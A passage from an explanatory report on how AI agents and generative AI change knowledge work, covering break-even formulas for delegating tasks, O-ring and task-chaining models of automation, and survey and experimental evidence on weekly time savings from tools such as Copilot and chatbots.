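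The second account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. It estimated how often agents succeed without human intervention, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for March and October. The table applies the break-even formula to a task in the middle of each length band. The "time budget" is pm, the most time a researcher can spend instructing and checking before delegation stops saving time.

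| Time by hand | Success in March | Time budget in March | Success in October | Time budget in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (band of 2 to 4) | 23% | 41 minutes | 46% | 83 minutes |
| 6 hours (band of 4 to 8) | 13% | 47 minutes | 35% | 126 minutes |

Longer tasks fail more often, but each success saves more hours, so they leave more time for instruction and checking before delegation stops saving time. Whether delegation saves time overall depends on how fast instruction and checking grow with the task. If a six-hour task took twice as long to instruct and check as a three-hour one, it would be the worse candidate for delegation, because the time available for that work is only about 1.5 times as large.

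OpenAI cautioned that the improvement since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. They could have learned which tasks agents handle well, or described their tasks better. Either would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same.

Delegating a task to an agent can save time even when a person has to intervene. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes instructing an agent on a six-hour task and 45 minutes checking the result, and the agent succeeds 35% of the time. If the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the expected time is 294 minutes. If another 45 minutes of steering raises the success rate to 70%, the expected time falls to 213 minutes. The times and the 70% rate are invented, but the example shows why people may rationally supervise an agent that could run alone.

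### Tasks that differ in more than length

Success also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users). For a task that takes an hour by hand, the time budget is 47 minutes for monitoring and 15 minutes for writing serving code.

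Monitoring comes with a stream of measurements that reveal many problems, while serving code has to fit a large existing system and keep working under heavy use. These differences may matter more than repetition, although monitoring is also repetitive, which fits the common summary that AI takes over such work. The published rates are not enough to separate these explanations, and the two kinds of task may also differ in average length.

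Fixing research infrastructure is a better test, because few people would call it simple. According to the September account, OpenAI staff found that agents excel at it. Several teams that had held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments noticed falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main internal support channels also fell. This evidence is partly anecdotal, but it fits the formula, because a failing experiment produces error messages that supply much of the context, and the researcher can often check a fix by rerunning the experiment.

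Choosing what to research has neither advantage. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, though plans are short and would make up a small share anyway. The Rundown AI reports that staff interviewed for the November account criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for the next one, GPT-6.2 Astra.

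### More hours at stake

Delegating a complex task can still save more time than delegating a simple one. If the success rate for the illustrative memo rises from 46% to 75%, delegating it saves 70 minutes, as much as delegating nine emails. But that is 29% of the time the memo takes by hand, compared with 75% for the email.

In the Claude data, complex tasks gained more than simpler ones, even proportionally. Appel and colleagues measured complexity by the years of schooling someone would need to understand the user's request. On average, requests at high-school level sped up by a factor of 9 and those at college level by a factor of 12. The success rate fell only slightly, from 70% for tasks below high-school level to 66% for college-level tasks. Complex tasks still gained more when the researchers discounted the speed-ups by the success rates.

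That discount leaves out the time users spend doing failed tasks by hand. With the break-even formula, a speed-up of 9 and a success rate of 70% give an expected time of 1/9 + 0.30, or 41% of the time by hand. For complex tasks, a speed-up of 12 and a success rate of 66% give 1/12 + 0.34, or 42%. Both amount to an overall speed-up of about 2.4, so the slightly lower success rate on complex tasks cancels their advantage in speed. The calculation is rough because it pairs the success rate for the simplest tasks with the speed-up at high-school level.

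The lower figure is also easier to believe, because even in the web-server trial developers were only about 2.3 times as fast with AI. Claude's estimates of working time correlate with actual times on software tasks, but Appel and colleagues treat the measures as directional rather than exact.

Years of schooling also measure complexity imperfectly. A question about tax law may take a college education to understand but still be short, self-contained and easy to look up. The Claude data are therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI helps mainly with low-skilled tasks, but weaker evidence about long tasks that depend on unwritten context, since users may never have brought such tasks to Claude.

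Claude judged that users could have completed the task by themselves in 88% of conversations. In the rest, using AI should be compared with learning a new skill, asking someone else or giving up, rather than with the time the task takes by hand. A 40% success rate may be very attractive to these users, provided they can tell whether the AI has done the task correctly.

Practice may also help with delegation. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) found that more experienced Claude users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. They may have learned to give better instructions and choose more suitable tasks, although people who had early success with Claude are more likely to keep using it.

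People who delegate the most complex work to AI agents seem to value the agents highly despite their failures. In a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's November account, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that sells such agents, so the figure does not measure productivity. But they gave this answer when agents working alone still failed at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks.

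## How faster steps add up, or fail to, across a workflow

A worker can save hours by delegating one task to AI and still have a nearly full week, because the other tasks take as long as before. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how much the week shrinks, but the estimate can be too high or too low if the tasks affect each other.

### The arithmetic of a week

If a step takes a share s of the working time and AI makes it k times as fast, it takes s/k of the old total afterwards. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is the sum over all steps:

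s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + … + sₙ/kₙ

Computer engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Applied to an invented 40-hour week, it gives:

| Work | Hours before | Speed-up | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and drafting | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Data work | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Meetings and judgement | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 1.45 | 27.5 |

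If checking the AI's work takes three hours, the total is 30.5 hours and the overall speed-up is only a factor of 1.3, even though AI made half of the week's work two to four times as fast. Even if AI did the first two kinds of work instantly and flawlessly, 20 hours of work would remain, so the overall speed-up can't exceed a factor of 2.

Each further improvement to the AI also saves less time. Doubling the speed of the data work again, from 4 to 8 times the original speed, would save another 1.25 hours. Getting through meetings and decisions 10% faster would save 1.8 hours, and cancelling one two-hour meeting would save more than either.

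The formula adds up hours, which suits one person working through a list, but it can overstate the gain for a team. Suppose a group of analysts drafts 12 reports a week, and the director who has to approve them can read eight. If AI doubles the drafting rate, the firm still finishes eight reports a week, because the director's review is the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole workflow. The backlog grows by 16 reports a week instead of four.

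### When one weak part spoils the whole

The formula also leaves out quality. In much knowledge work, one bad part ruins the rest, as when an excellent analysis uses the wrong data.

The standard model of such work comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. It is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a product requires many tasks, and all of them have to succeed for it to have its full value. In the simplest version, the value of the product is the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, so ten tasks at 95% of full quality give a product worth about 60% of its full value. The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* describes as crucial the assumption that several low-skilled workers can't replace one highly skilled worker, just as two mediocre recommendations can't replace a good one.

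When tasks' contributions to a result multiply, each task is more valuable if the others go well. Autor applied this point to automation in a 2015 article, which Deranty and Corbin quote.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) turned this idea into a model of a single job. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and the quality of each task depends on the time it gets. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and can give more attention to a difficult negotiation.

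The economics blogger aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model's functional form. A worker with h hours and productivity a splits the time evenly among n tasks, so each has quality a·h/n. If machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, output becomes:

θ^k × (a·h / (n − k))^(n − k)

If a job has four tasks and a·h is 4, each task has quality 1 when the worker divides the time evenly, and output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

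| Tasks automated | Quality of each human task | Output | Machine quality needed for this step to raise output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.37 × θ | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 × θ² | 0.59 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 × θ³ | 1 |
| 4 | none left | θ⁴ | 4 |

With one task automated, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three. Output becomes 1.33³ × θ, or 2.37 × θ, where θ is the machine's quality relative to the worker's original quality. Automation therefore raises output if θ is above 0.42, so the machine can do its task less than half as well as the worker did. Automating a second task changes output to 4 × θ², which is an improvement if θ is above 0.59. The threshold keeps rising because the worker has more time for each remaining task and does it better. When one task is left, the worker spends the whole week on it and reaches quality 4, which a machine would have to beat.

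Comparing person and machine one task at a time, with the worker's hours on each task fixed, would set the threshold at 1 for all four tasks. A machine of quality 0.8 would then be given no tasks, although it could usefully do two. A machine of quality 1.1 would be given all four, which would reduce output from 5.3 (with three tasks automated) to 1.5.

### Bundled adoption and the worker's pay

The table leaves out what machines cost. With that cost included, automating two tasks may be worthwhile even when automating only one isn't. With machines of quality 1, automating the first task adds 1.37 to output and automating the second adds 1.63. If each machine costs 1.45 in the same units, the first one alone loses money, but the pair costs 2.90 and adds 3.00.

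This is what Gans and Goldfarb mean by bundled adoption. At that price, a firm would automate nothing as machine quality rose to 0.98, then automate two tasks at once when it reached 0.99. An outside observer might conclude that the technology had suddenly improved. A pilot that automates a single task could also fail at a firm where a larger project would have succeeded.

Gans and Goldfarb also show that labour income can rise under partial automation. In the example, output is 1 before automation, and 1% more working time raises it by about 4%, or 0.04, because the extra time improves all four tasks. When machines of quality 1 do two of the tasks, output is 4, and 1% more time raises it by only 2%, but that is 0.08. An extra hour of the worker's time is therefore worth twice as much as before. The gain from 1% more time falls back to 0.04 with three tasks automated, and to zero with all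 four.

The worker may not get any of this gain. At a price of 1.45 per machine, the suppliers take 2.90 of the extra 3.00, leaving 0.10 for the firm and the worker to share. Cheaper machines would leave them much more to bargain over.

The threshold of 4 for the last task also understates the threat to the worker, because it leaves out the wage. If machines of quality 1 were free, a firm would produce 4 with a worker on two of the tasks and 1 without a worker, so it would prefer to do without one if the wage were above 3. aleximas thinks firms therefore try harder to automate the last task in a job than one task out of twenty, since only the last one saves a salary. On that reasoning, a long-haul truck driver, whose job has a few core functions, is more at risk than a management consultant with seven or eight complementary tasks, even though the consultant scores higher on exposure to AI.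 Gans adds that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker may be more valuable than ever but the firm's alternative to employing them has also improved.

These results come from a model and depend on workers moving their freed time to the remaining tasks. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) points out that most models assume workers can do this with no restrictions. If the worker in the example couldn't move any time, the other three tasks would stay at quality 1, and a machine would need quality 1 instead of 0.42 to be worth using on the first task. Real jobs are probably somewhere in between. For example, a management analyst can't interview a warehouse manager for longer just because the report took less time to draft.

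The economists Andrey and Seth raise two other doubts in their podcast episode *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*. A worker may take the freed time as leisure. Ability also doesn't move between tasks the way hours do. If height stopped mattering in basketball, for example, tall players wouldn't become more agile.

Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) assumes that doing one task makes people better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks then adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks machines can't do. Automating the rest adds more. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, by contrast, even a poor machine is worth using on the first task.

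Gans lists the data that would help settle such questions, including how long workers spend on each task before and after adopting AI, and how good their remaining work is. The experiments on single tasks didn't measure either.

### One check for several steps

The O-ring model multiplies qualities, so it makes no difference which task comes first. Order is central to Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. Their example is a data scientist whose work has five steps:

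1. Define the business question.
2. Find and fetch the data.
3. Build the analysis.
4. Draft the report.
5. Present the findings.

The data scientist does steps 1 and 5 by hand and asks an AI for a report. The AI fetches the data (step 2), runs the analysis (step 3) and writes the draft (step 4). The data scientist checks only the draft, so steps 2 and 3 are automated and step 4 is augmented. Steps 2 to 4 form a chain that needs only one piece of human work, so the five-step workflow now needs three.

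The expected human time for each arrangement is:

- a manual step: the time it takes by hand
- an augmented step: t / q, where t is the time to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and q is the chance that the attempt succeeds
- a chain: t for the last step, divided by the success chances of all its steps multiplied together

The worker repeats an attempt until it succeeds, so for a single step the comparison with manual work is the same as in the break-even formula for delegation. A chain of any length needs only one check per attempt, but a mistake in any step spoils the whole attempt.

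Suppose that each of the data scientist's three middle steps takes 15 minutes to instruct and check, and that the AI gets each right 90% of the time. Checking each step separately and repeating it until it is right takes 50 minutes on average (three times 15/0.9). Running the steps as a chain, with 15 minutes to instruct and check all three together on each attempt, takes 21 minutes on average (15/0.729). If the AI gets each step right only half the time, the chain takes two hours and the separate checks take an hour and a half. The two methods take the same time when the success rate per step is about 58%.

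### Why AI may get a step that people do better

Firms would normally give each step to whoever does it at lower cost. Demirer and colleagues show that this rule can fail, with a three-step example in arbitrary units of time:

| Step | By hand | Instructing and checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, step by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
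| C | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, a person should do A and B and AI should do C, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4. But if AI does all three steps and a person checks only the result of C, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6.

AI does step B, despite being bad at it, because this allows steps A, B and C to run as one chain. The chain succeeds only 26% of the time and takes almost four attempts on average, but each attempt costs just 4. Doing B by hand would break the chain, and someone would then have to do or check A, at a cost of 25. Without A, it would be better to do B by hand, because chaining B and C would cost 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing B by hand and C with AI.

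The example generously assumes that the check at the end of the chain, which takes 4, will catch any mistake in step A, even though a person reviewing the AI's work on A directly would take 25. In a footnote, Demirer and colleagues say that checks could take longer for longer chains without changing the basic mechanism, provided the extra time is small enough. In this example, the chain beats the step-by-step arrangement until the final check takes about 9. But if finding a mistake in A takes 25, the chain is far worse than doing the work by hand.

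If the analysis is a program with good tests, running it quickly shows whether an earlier step went wrong. But a well-written report based on the wrong definition of overtime may look perfect. The model doesn't account for failed attempts that pass the check, yet many consultants in the jagged-frontier experiment accepted such answers. Chains are therefore most attractive where the final output reveals earlier mistakes.

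### Why scattered steps gain less

Two workflows can contain the same steps and gain different amounts from AI. Demirer and colleagues consider two steps that AI does fairly well and two copies of the difficult step B. Each of the easier steps takes 8 units of effort by hand, or 6 to instruct the AI and check its work, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. If someone checked each easier step separately, it would take 8.6 units with AI, slightly more than by hand.

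If easy and difficult steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the workflow costs 28. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check for 12.2 instead of 16, which reduces the total to 24.2. An exposure score that counts the steps AI can do would be the same for both workflows.

Demirer and colleagues measure this with a fragmentation index, which is higher when the steps that suit AI are more scattered. They prove that the index stays within fixed multiples of the firm's lowest achievable cost, so it can serve as a proxy for that cost without a search through every possible arrangement.

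Chains also make the gains from better AI uneven. In another of the paper's examples, a person needs 6 units of time for a difficult step and 8 for an easy one. AI of quality α succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the difficult one with probability α¹¹. The firm doesn't use AI when α is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and above that it does both as a chain. Raising α from 0.80 to 0.90 reduces the total time only from 11.0 to 10.4, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 reduces the time to 7.4. A firm could reasonably find one generation of AI disappointing and the next very useful, even if the second improvement in quality was smaller.

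The paper also has a long-run version, in which firms redraw the boundaries between jobs. It doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

### Testing the chain model

Demirer and colleagues used the human exposure labels from Eloundou and colleagues to identify which steps AI could do, and an Anthropic dataset that sorts conversations with Claude into O\*NET tasks to identify which steps people use it for. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks into the most reasonable sequence.

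They also used a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and order management, published by the American Productivity & Quality Center, a membership organisation. The center's working groups list the activities in the order practitioners do them. The catalogue has 13,482 steps in 525 groups. It has no AI labels, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task. Many steps had no good match, and only 4% received a label for AI use, compared with 13% in O\*NET.

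In the first test, steps done with AI came in unbroken runs more often than they did in 1,000 random reshufflings of the same steps. But the runs were short, averaging 1.45 steps in the O\*NET data and 1.16 in the business processes. Most of these "chains" must therefore be single steps, which save no checks.

For the second test, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations, using 10,708 O\*NET tasks. After controlling for the type of occupation or activity, they found that a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task immediately before or after it did. Tasks two places away made no detectable difference. The effect of immediate neighbours was weaker when the researchers shuffled the order of tasks within each occupation, which would not have happened if the effect only reflected a general enthusiasm for AI in some occupations. This makes the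 result the best evidence for the model. The researchers had too few suitable cases to repeat the test on the business processes.

The third test was whether workflows with more scattered steps use less AI than others with the same share of exposed steps. The two datasets gave different answers:

| Change in AI use for one standard deviation more of | O\*NET occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
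| Exposed steps | 0.39 to 0.49 higher | 0.28 to 0.42 higher |
| Fragmentation | 0.01 to 0.09 lower, not significant | 0.26 to 0.35 lower |

The changes are also in standard deviations. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the effect appears where someone has properly recorded the order of the steps. That is plausible, since relying on a language model's estimate of the order would make any effect that depends on it harder to detect. But it means the evidence on fragmentation covers operational processes, not knowledge work in general. Their June 2026 summary states the result without this qualification, which the October version of the paper includes.

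### How much the generated order matters

A language model might place similar tasks next to each other because their descriptions sound alike. Since similar tasks tend to be similarly suited to AI, runs of AI use could then appear even if no worker ever combined the steps. Demirer and colleagues reached the same conclusions with ten other prompts and when they left out rarely performed tasks. They also tested the model on steps whose true order they knew, taken from the business processes and from eight logs of real work, and it recovered that order "to a substantial degree".

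These checks make it unlikely that the results come from one badly worded prompt, but they don't rule out that neighbouring steps really are alike. For example, someone who writes a summary and then a cover letter may use AI for both and check each carefully. The business-process data could have another problem, because two neighbouring steps with similar wording may match the same O\*NET task and get the same label.

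The AI data have limits too. As Bick and colleagues showed, chat logs are a poor guide to which occupations use AI. The labels also don't show whether a person checked the output between two steps, which is central to the theory. Some tasks labelled as automated come just before a manual one, which the model doesn't allow, so the researchers treated automated and augmented steps alike. They describe all their results as associations, not causal effects.

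People seem to use AI for neighbouring steps more often than expected by chance, but it is much less certain that they do so to reduce the number of checks needed.

### Which model fits which work

Most economic models of automation treat tasks as technologically independent. They may still assume that a product needs all of its tasks, but whether a machine should do one of them doesn't depend on who does the next. Their predictions differ from those of the two newer models:

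| | Independent tasks | O-ring model | Chain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides who does a step | Its own cost and quality | Also how much of the job machines already do | Also who does the neighbouring steps |
| Effect on the remaining human steps | No direct effect on their quality | They get more time and improve | AI may take them over to avoid a check |
| Adoption as AI improves | Task by task | Sometimes several tasks at once | In jumps, as longer chains become worthwhile |
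| What an exposure score leaves out | Cost and demand | The bottlenecks | The order of the steps |

Treating tasks as independent works well when each one produces something useful by itself. When a support agent answers forty unrelated questions a day, for example, a poor answer to one customer doesn't spoil the answer to the next. Partial automation can make sense even when tasks aren't linked. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how accurate an AI system to use for a task, and the cheapest choice often leaves part of the work to people.

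The O-ring model fits work that a client judges as a whole and that improves with more attention. A recommendation to merge two departments is only as good as its weakest part, so an analyst who saves three hours on charts may do well to spend them on interviews. The model fits badly when extra attention adds nothing useful, as with a routine expense report.

AI can carry out a chain of tasks only if the steps follow one another, it can pass its own output from one step to the next, and the final product is quick to check. A weekly sales report, which goes from database query to chart to paragraph, nearly meets these conditions. An analyst's job can include all three kinds of work, so a single score for the job's exposure to AI combines tasks that will respond to AI in different ways.

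Andrey and Seth give O-ring reasoning a weight of about 80% for an individual worker but only 20% to 30% for a whole economy. These figures are rough personal judgements, but the argument behind them is sensible. A worker is stuck with a weak skill, whereas an economy can buy the missing part elsewhere or make the product another way, especially over a period of years.

Whether a forecast treats tasks as separable or as complements can change its result by a factor of two or more. According to The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains*, the January 2026 report by Appel and colleagues estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth if tasks were separable. The estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points when they treated tasks as complements, and to 0.6 when they also allowed for AI's failures. Appel and colleagues assumed that tasks were complements and did not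 test whether they are, so the lower estimates do not empirically confirm the O-ring model, although The Scaffold, which sells assessments of how far AI could take over a job, says they do.

If slow human tasks hold back everything else, the economy gains less from AI, but pay can rise for people who do those tasks well because they become more valuable.

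## What a working week gains, and where the saved time goes

Generative AI saved American workers about 2.2% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, or 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. This is the latest figure in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly series based on workers' own reports. It is compatible with the much larger savings of 20% to 50% found in many trials of single tasks.

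### From the task to the week

Bick and colleagues survey a nationally representative sample of adults aged 18 to 64. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Non-users count as saving nothing. For the same quarter, *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that in the past week 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work and AI had assisted with 6.3% of all working hours.

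These figures allow a rough breakdown of the total. If users work the same hours as everyone else, they use AI for 16.1% of their time (6.3/39.2). Each hour of work with AI saves 0.344 hours (2.17/6.3). Multiplying the share of users by these two figures gives the national saving:

0.392 × 0.161 × 0.344 = 0.0217, or about 2.2%

The last factor means that an hour of work with AI would take 1.34 hours without it, a saving of about 26%. That is close to the gains in the trials of everyday programming and of checking court files. As the formula for workflow time implies, the total saving is small because most people don't use AI in a given week, and those who do spend only about one hour in six using it.

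The national figure has risen by about half since the fourth quarter of 2024, when it was 1.4%. Nearly all of this growth seems to come from new users, because the time saved per user has barely changed. In November 2024, the average user saved 5.4% of working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. Dividing the latest national figure by the share of workers who use AI gives 5.5%, even though AI models improved greatly in the meantime.

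Recent adopters may use AI less than early adopters did, which would hide growing savings among the early adopters. The question may also hide some growth because its top answer is "more than 4" hours, so a worker who saves five hours and one who saves fifteen give the same answer. In November 2024, 20.5% of users already reported saving four hours or more.

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) separated out larger time savings in a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Among the workers surveyed, 55% did not use AI regularly, and 33% said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Averaged over the whole workforce, their savings alone come to at least 43 minutes per worker a week, nearly as much as Bick and colleagues find for all workers together. Either the national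 series misses some of the largest savings, or the people who report them exaggerate.

### Two hours less email

The best evidence on the working week comes from an experiment that recorded what people did instead of asking them. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms for six months. The firms gave 3,684 randomly chosen workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email, meetings and documents. The other 3,453 did not get it, but most workers could still use tools such as ChatGPT, so the experiment measures what Copilot adds to these. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, organised the experiment with the firms, but random assignment and software logs leave much less room for bias than a customer survey would.

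Before the experiment, participants averaged 11.7 hours a week on email. About 80% of those with access used Copilot, and in the second half of the experiment these users spent about two hours less on email each week, a fall of 17%. They also worked about 22 minutes less outside regular hours. Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the number or mix of tasks workers did.

Earlier versions of the study are still in circulation and give different figures:

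| Version | Who counts as a user | Weekly email time, everyone offered access | Weekly email time, users |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Workers who used the tool | 1.4 hours less | 3 hours less (25%) |
| Later version with 7,137 workers | Workers who used it in more than half of the weeks | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less (31%) |
| 2026 update | The 80% who used it, in the second half of the experiment | 1.4 hours less (12%) | About 2 hours less (17%) |

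Dillon and colleagues published the April figures when the sample was still about 6,000 workers. The 2026 figure for everyone offered access comes from a trade summary, Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*.

The effect of offering access barely differs between the versions, but the number of people who share it does. Random assignment directly shows only what happens when a firm offers Copilot to a worker. To estimate what happens when a worker uses it, researchers divide by the share of workers who did:

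effect on users = effect of the offer / share who used it

If the offer reduces email by an average of 1.3 hours per worker and only 36% of workers count as users, users must have saved an average of 3.6 hours each. If 80% count as users, an average reduction of 1.4 hours per worker works out to 1.75 hours per user, roughly the published two hours.

This calculation assumes that access had no effect on anyone not counted as a user. This is doubtful under the strict definition, because someone who used Copilot in a third of the weeks probably saved some time too, and the calculation adds that time to the regular users' savings. The latest figure is therefore the better guide to what an ordinary user saves.

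An even earlier report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covered 56 of the firms. It found that users spent half an hour less a week reading email and finished documents 12% faster. The half hour covers only reading, whereas the later versions count all time spent in Outlook, Microsoft's email program.

Workers with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before, and no more slowly, so they were getting through about the same amount of email in less time. In the version that counted only regular users, workers also gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", meaning blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email activity. The logs don't show whether people concentrated during those blocks, and part of the gain follows from the definition, because handling email in fewer and shorter sessions leaves more time without it.

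### Why meetings did not get shorter

Participants used Copilot most often in Teams, Microsoft's online meeting program, but still spent about five hours a week in meetings. Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations.

People may hold more meetings when meetings become more useful. If Copilot takes the notes, a team may decide to brainstorm together instead of sending drafts back and forth. But few people want to do more email once it gets quicker.

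The other explanation is coordination. An analyst can change how she handles her inbox without asking anyone, but everyone who attends the Monday meeting has to agree to shorten it, and most of her colleagues had no Copilot. Dillon and colleagues find more support for this explanation. For example, time in recurring meetings didn't change, but workers with Copilot became slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which they could do on their own.

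The coordination account explains the results for documents less well. Workers with access finished documents they wrote with colleagues in about 14% less time, but documents they wrote alone took as long as before. These times are in calendar days, not hours of work. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may have been more comfortable using AI to keep up with colleagues' edits than to draft text.

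If coordination is the obstacle, Copilot should change work more in teams where many people have it. Dillon and colleagues compared workers whose share of close colleagues with Copilot was above the median with those below it, and found no significant differences. But this was a weak test, because the median share was only 12%, and the average in the upper half was only 37%. The experiment can't show what happens when a whole department gets AI and reorganises its meetings around the technology.

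In the logs, some of the best-studied tasks also take up little of the week. Even participants who regularly used Word spent only 1.6 hours a week in it. If AI cut that time by 40%, as it did for Noy and Zhang's participants on short writing tasks, they would save 39 minutes, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week.

The experiment took place in Copilot's first year, and the tools have improved a lot since then, but the pattern seems to have lasted. In a Gallup survey described in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort.

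### Danish workers save time but not paid hours

If AI saves people time, they might work fewer hours or earn more. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for both effects in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations with high exposure to AI, across 7,000 workplaces, in late 2023 and in 2024. They then matched the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

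AI chatbots were already common. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers encouraged their use for 43% of the workers and prohibited it for only 6%. Adoption was 41% in workplaces with no policy, and 93% where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own chatbot and offered training.

The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, estimated that users saved about 3% of their working hours on average, though nearly one in five saved more than an hour on each day they used a chatbot.

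Humlum and Vestergaard looked for effects on pay and hours using difference-in-differences. For earnings, they took the change for chatbot users after ChatGPT's launch and subtracted the change for comparable non-users in the same occupation. Users earned more than non-users even before ChatGPT existed, so simply comparing the two groups' earnings after the launch would have attributed that earlier gap to AI.

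The researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after the launch. The same was true of daily users and of people who reported large time savings. According to another summary of the study, it also held in occupations with flexible pay, where more productive workers would have the best chance of earning more. Of the users, 98% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

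If users had taken all of a 3% time saving as shorter paid hours, the study should have detected the change, but it could easily have missed a reduction of 1%. Official records also probably miss salaried employees who finish at four on a Friday and are paid until five.

Most of the saved time went back into the job. 85% of users said they spent it on other tasks, while far fewer said they did more of the task that had become quicker or took more leisure. About 8% of users in workplaces without an AI policy had taken on tasks that didn't exist before chatbots, and at least twice that share had done so where employers actively supported AI. Of these new tasks, 42% involved generating content, 35% reviewing AI output or checking that it complied with rules, and 26% integrating chatbots into work.

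The 2026 revision has a new title and focuses more on these new tasks. Its records still end in December 2024, so it provides little evidence about agents, which few offices were using by then.

On a common scale, the experiment and the surveys give similar results for users:

| Study | Evidence | Group | Time saved in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Random assignment and software logs | Everyone offered Copilot | 1.4 hours, email only |
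| Dillon and colleagues | Random assignment and software logs | Copilot users | About 2 hours, email only |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Self-report | Danish chatbot users | About 1.2 hours |
| St. Louis Fed, November 2024 | Self-report | US users in the past week | 2.2 hours |
| Bick and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 | Self-report | All US workers | 0.9 hours |

The agreement between the experiment and the surveys is reassuring, because programmers' impressions of AI were badly wrong in METR's first trial. But it may be partly coincidence, since the experiment counted only email and the surveys cover everything people do with AI.

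### Checking, rework and other people's drafts

Workers spend some of the time AI saves on checking and correcting its output. In a 2026 survey with Paul Leonardi, who studies technology in organisations, respondents reported saving 11 hours a week and spending six on this work. These figures are also self-reported, and they imply a net saving of five hours only if respondents had not already allowed for the checking when they estimated their savings.

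Bick and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how long the same amount of work would have taken without AI. A careful respondent will include the time spent prompting and checking. However, the lowest answer option is "less than 1 additional hour", so no one can report that AI slowed them down, as it did on about one in six tasks in Epoch AI's survey. The national series counts such losses as zero or a small gain, which makes its average too high.

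Supervising AI also takes attention, which becomes a limit of its own in firms that run many agents.

When one person saves time with AI, the checking can fall on someone who never used it for the task. The new tasks in the Danish survey, for example, include detecting homework that pupils wrote with a chatbot, which takes up teachers' time and wasn't part of their job in 2021.

Time saved by one worker can become extra work for colleagues. Suppose an analyst uses AI to write a project update in 10 minutes instead of 50. The update reads well but is long and vague, so six colleagues each need eight extra minutes to work out what has changed. The analyst saves 40 minutes but the colleagues lose 48 in total, so the firm is worse off. In a survey, the analyst would truthfully report a saving, but the colleagues wouldn't report their loss, because they didn't use AI and may not know that the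 analyst did.

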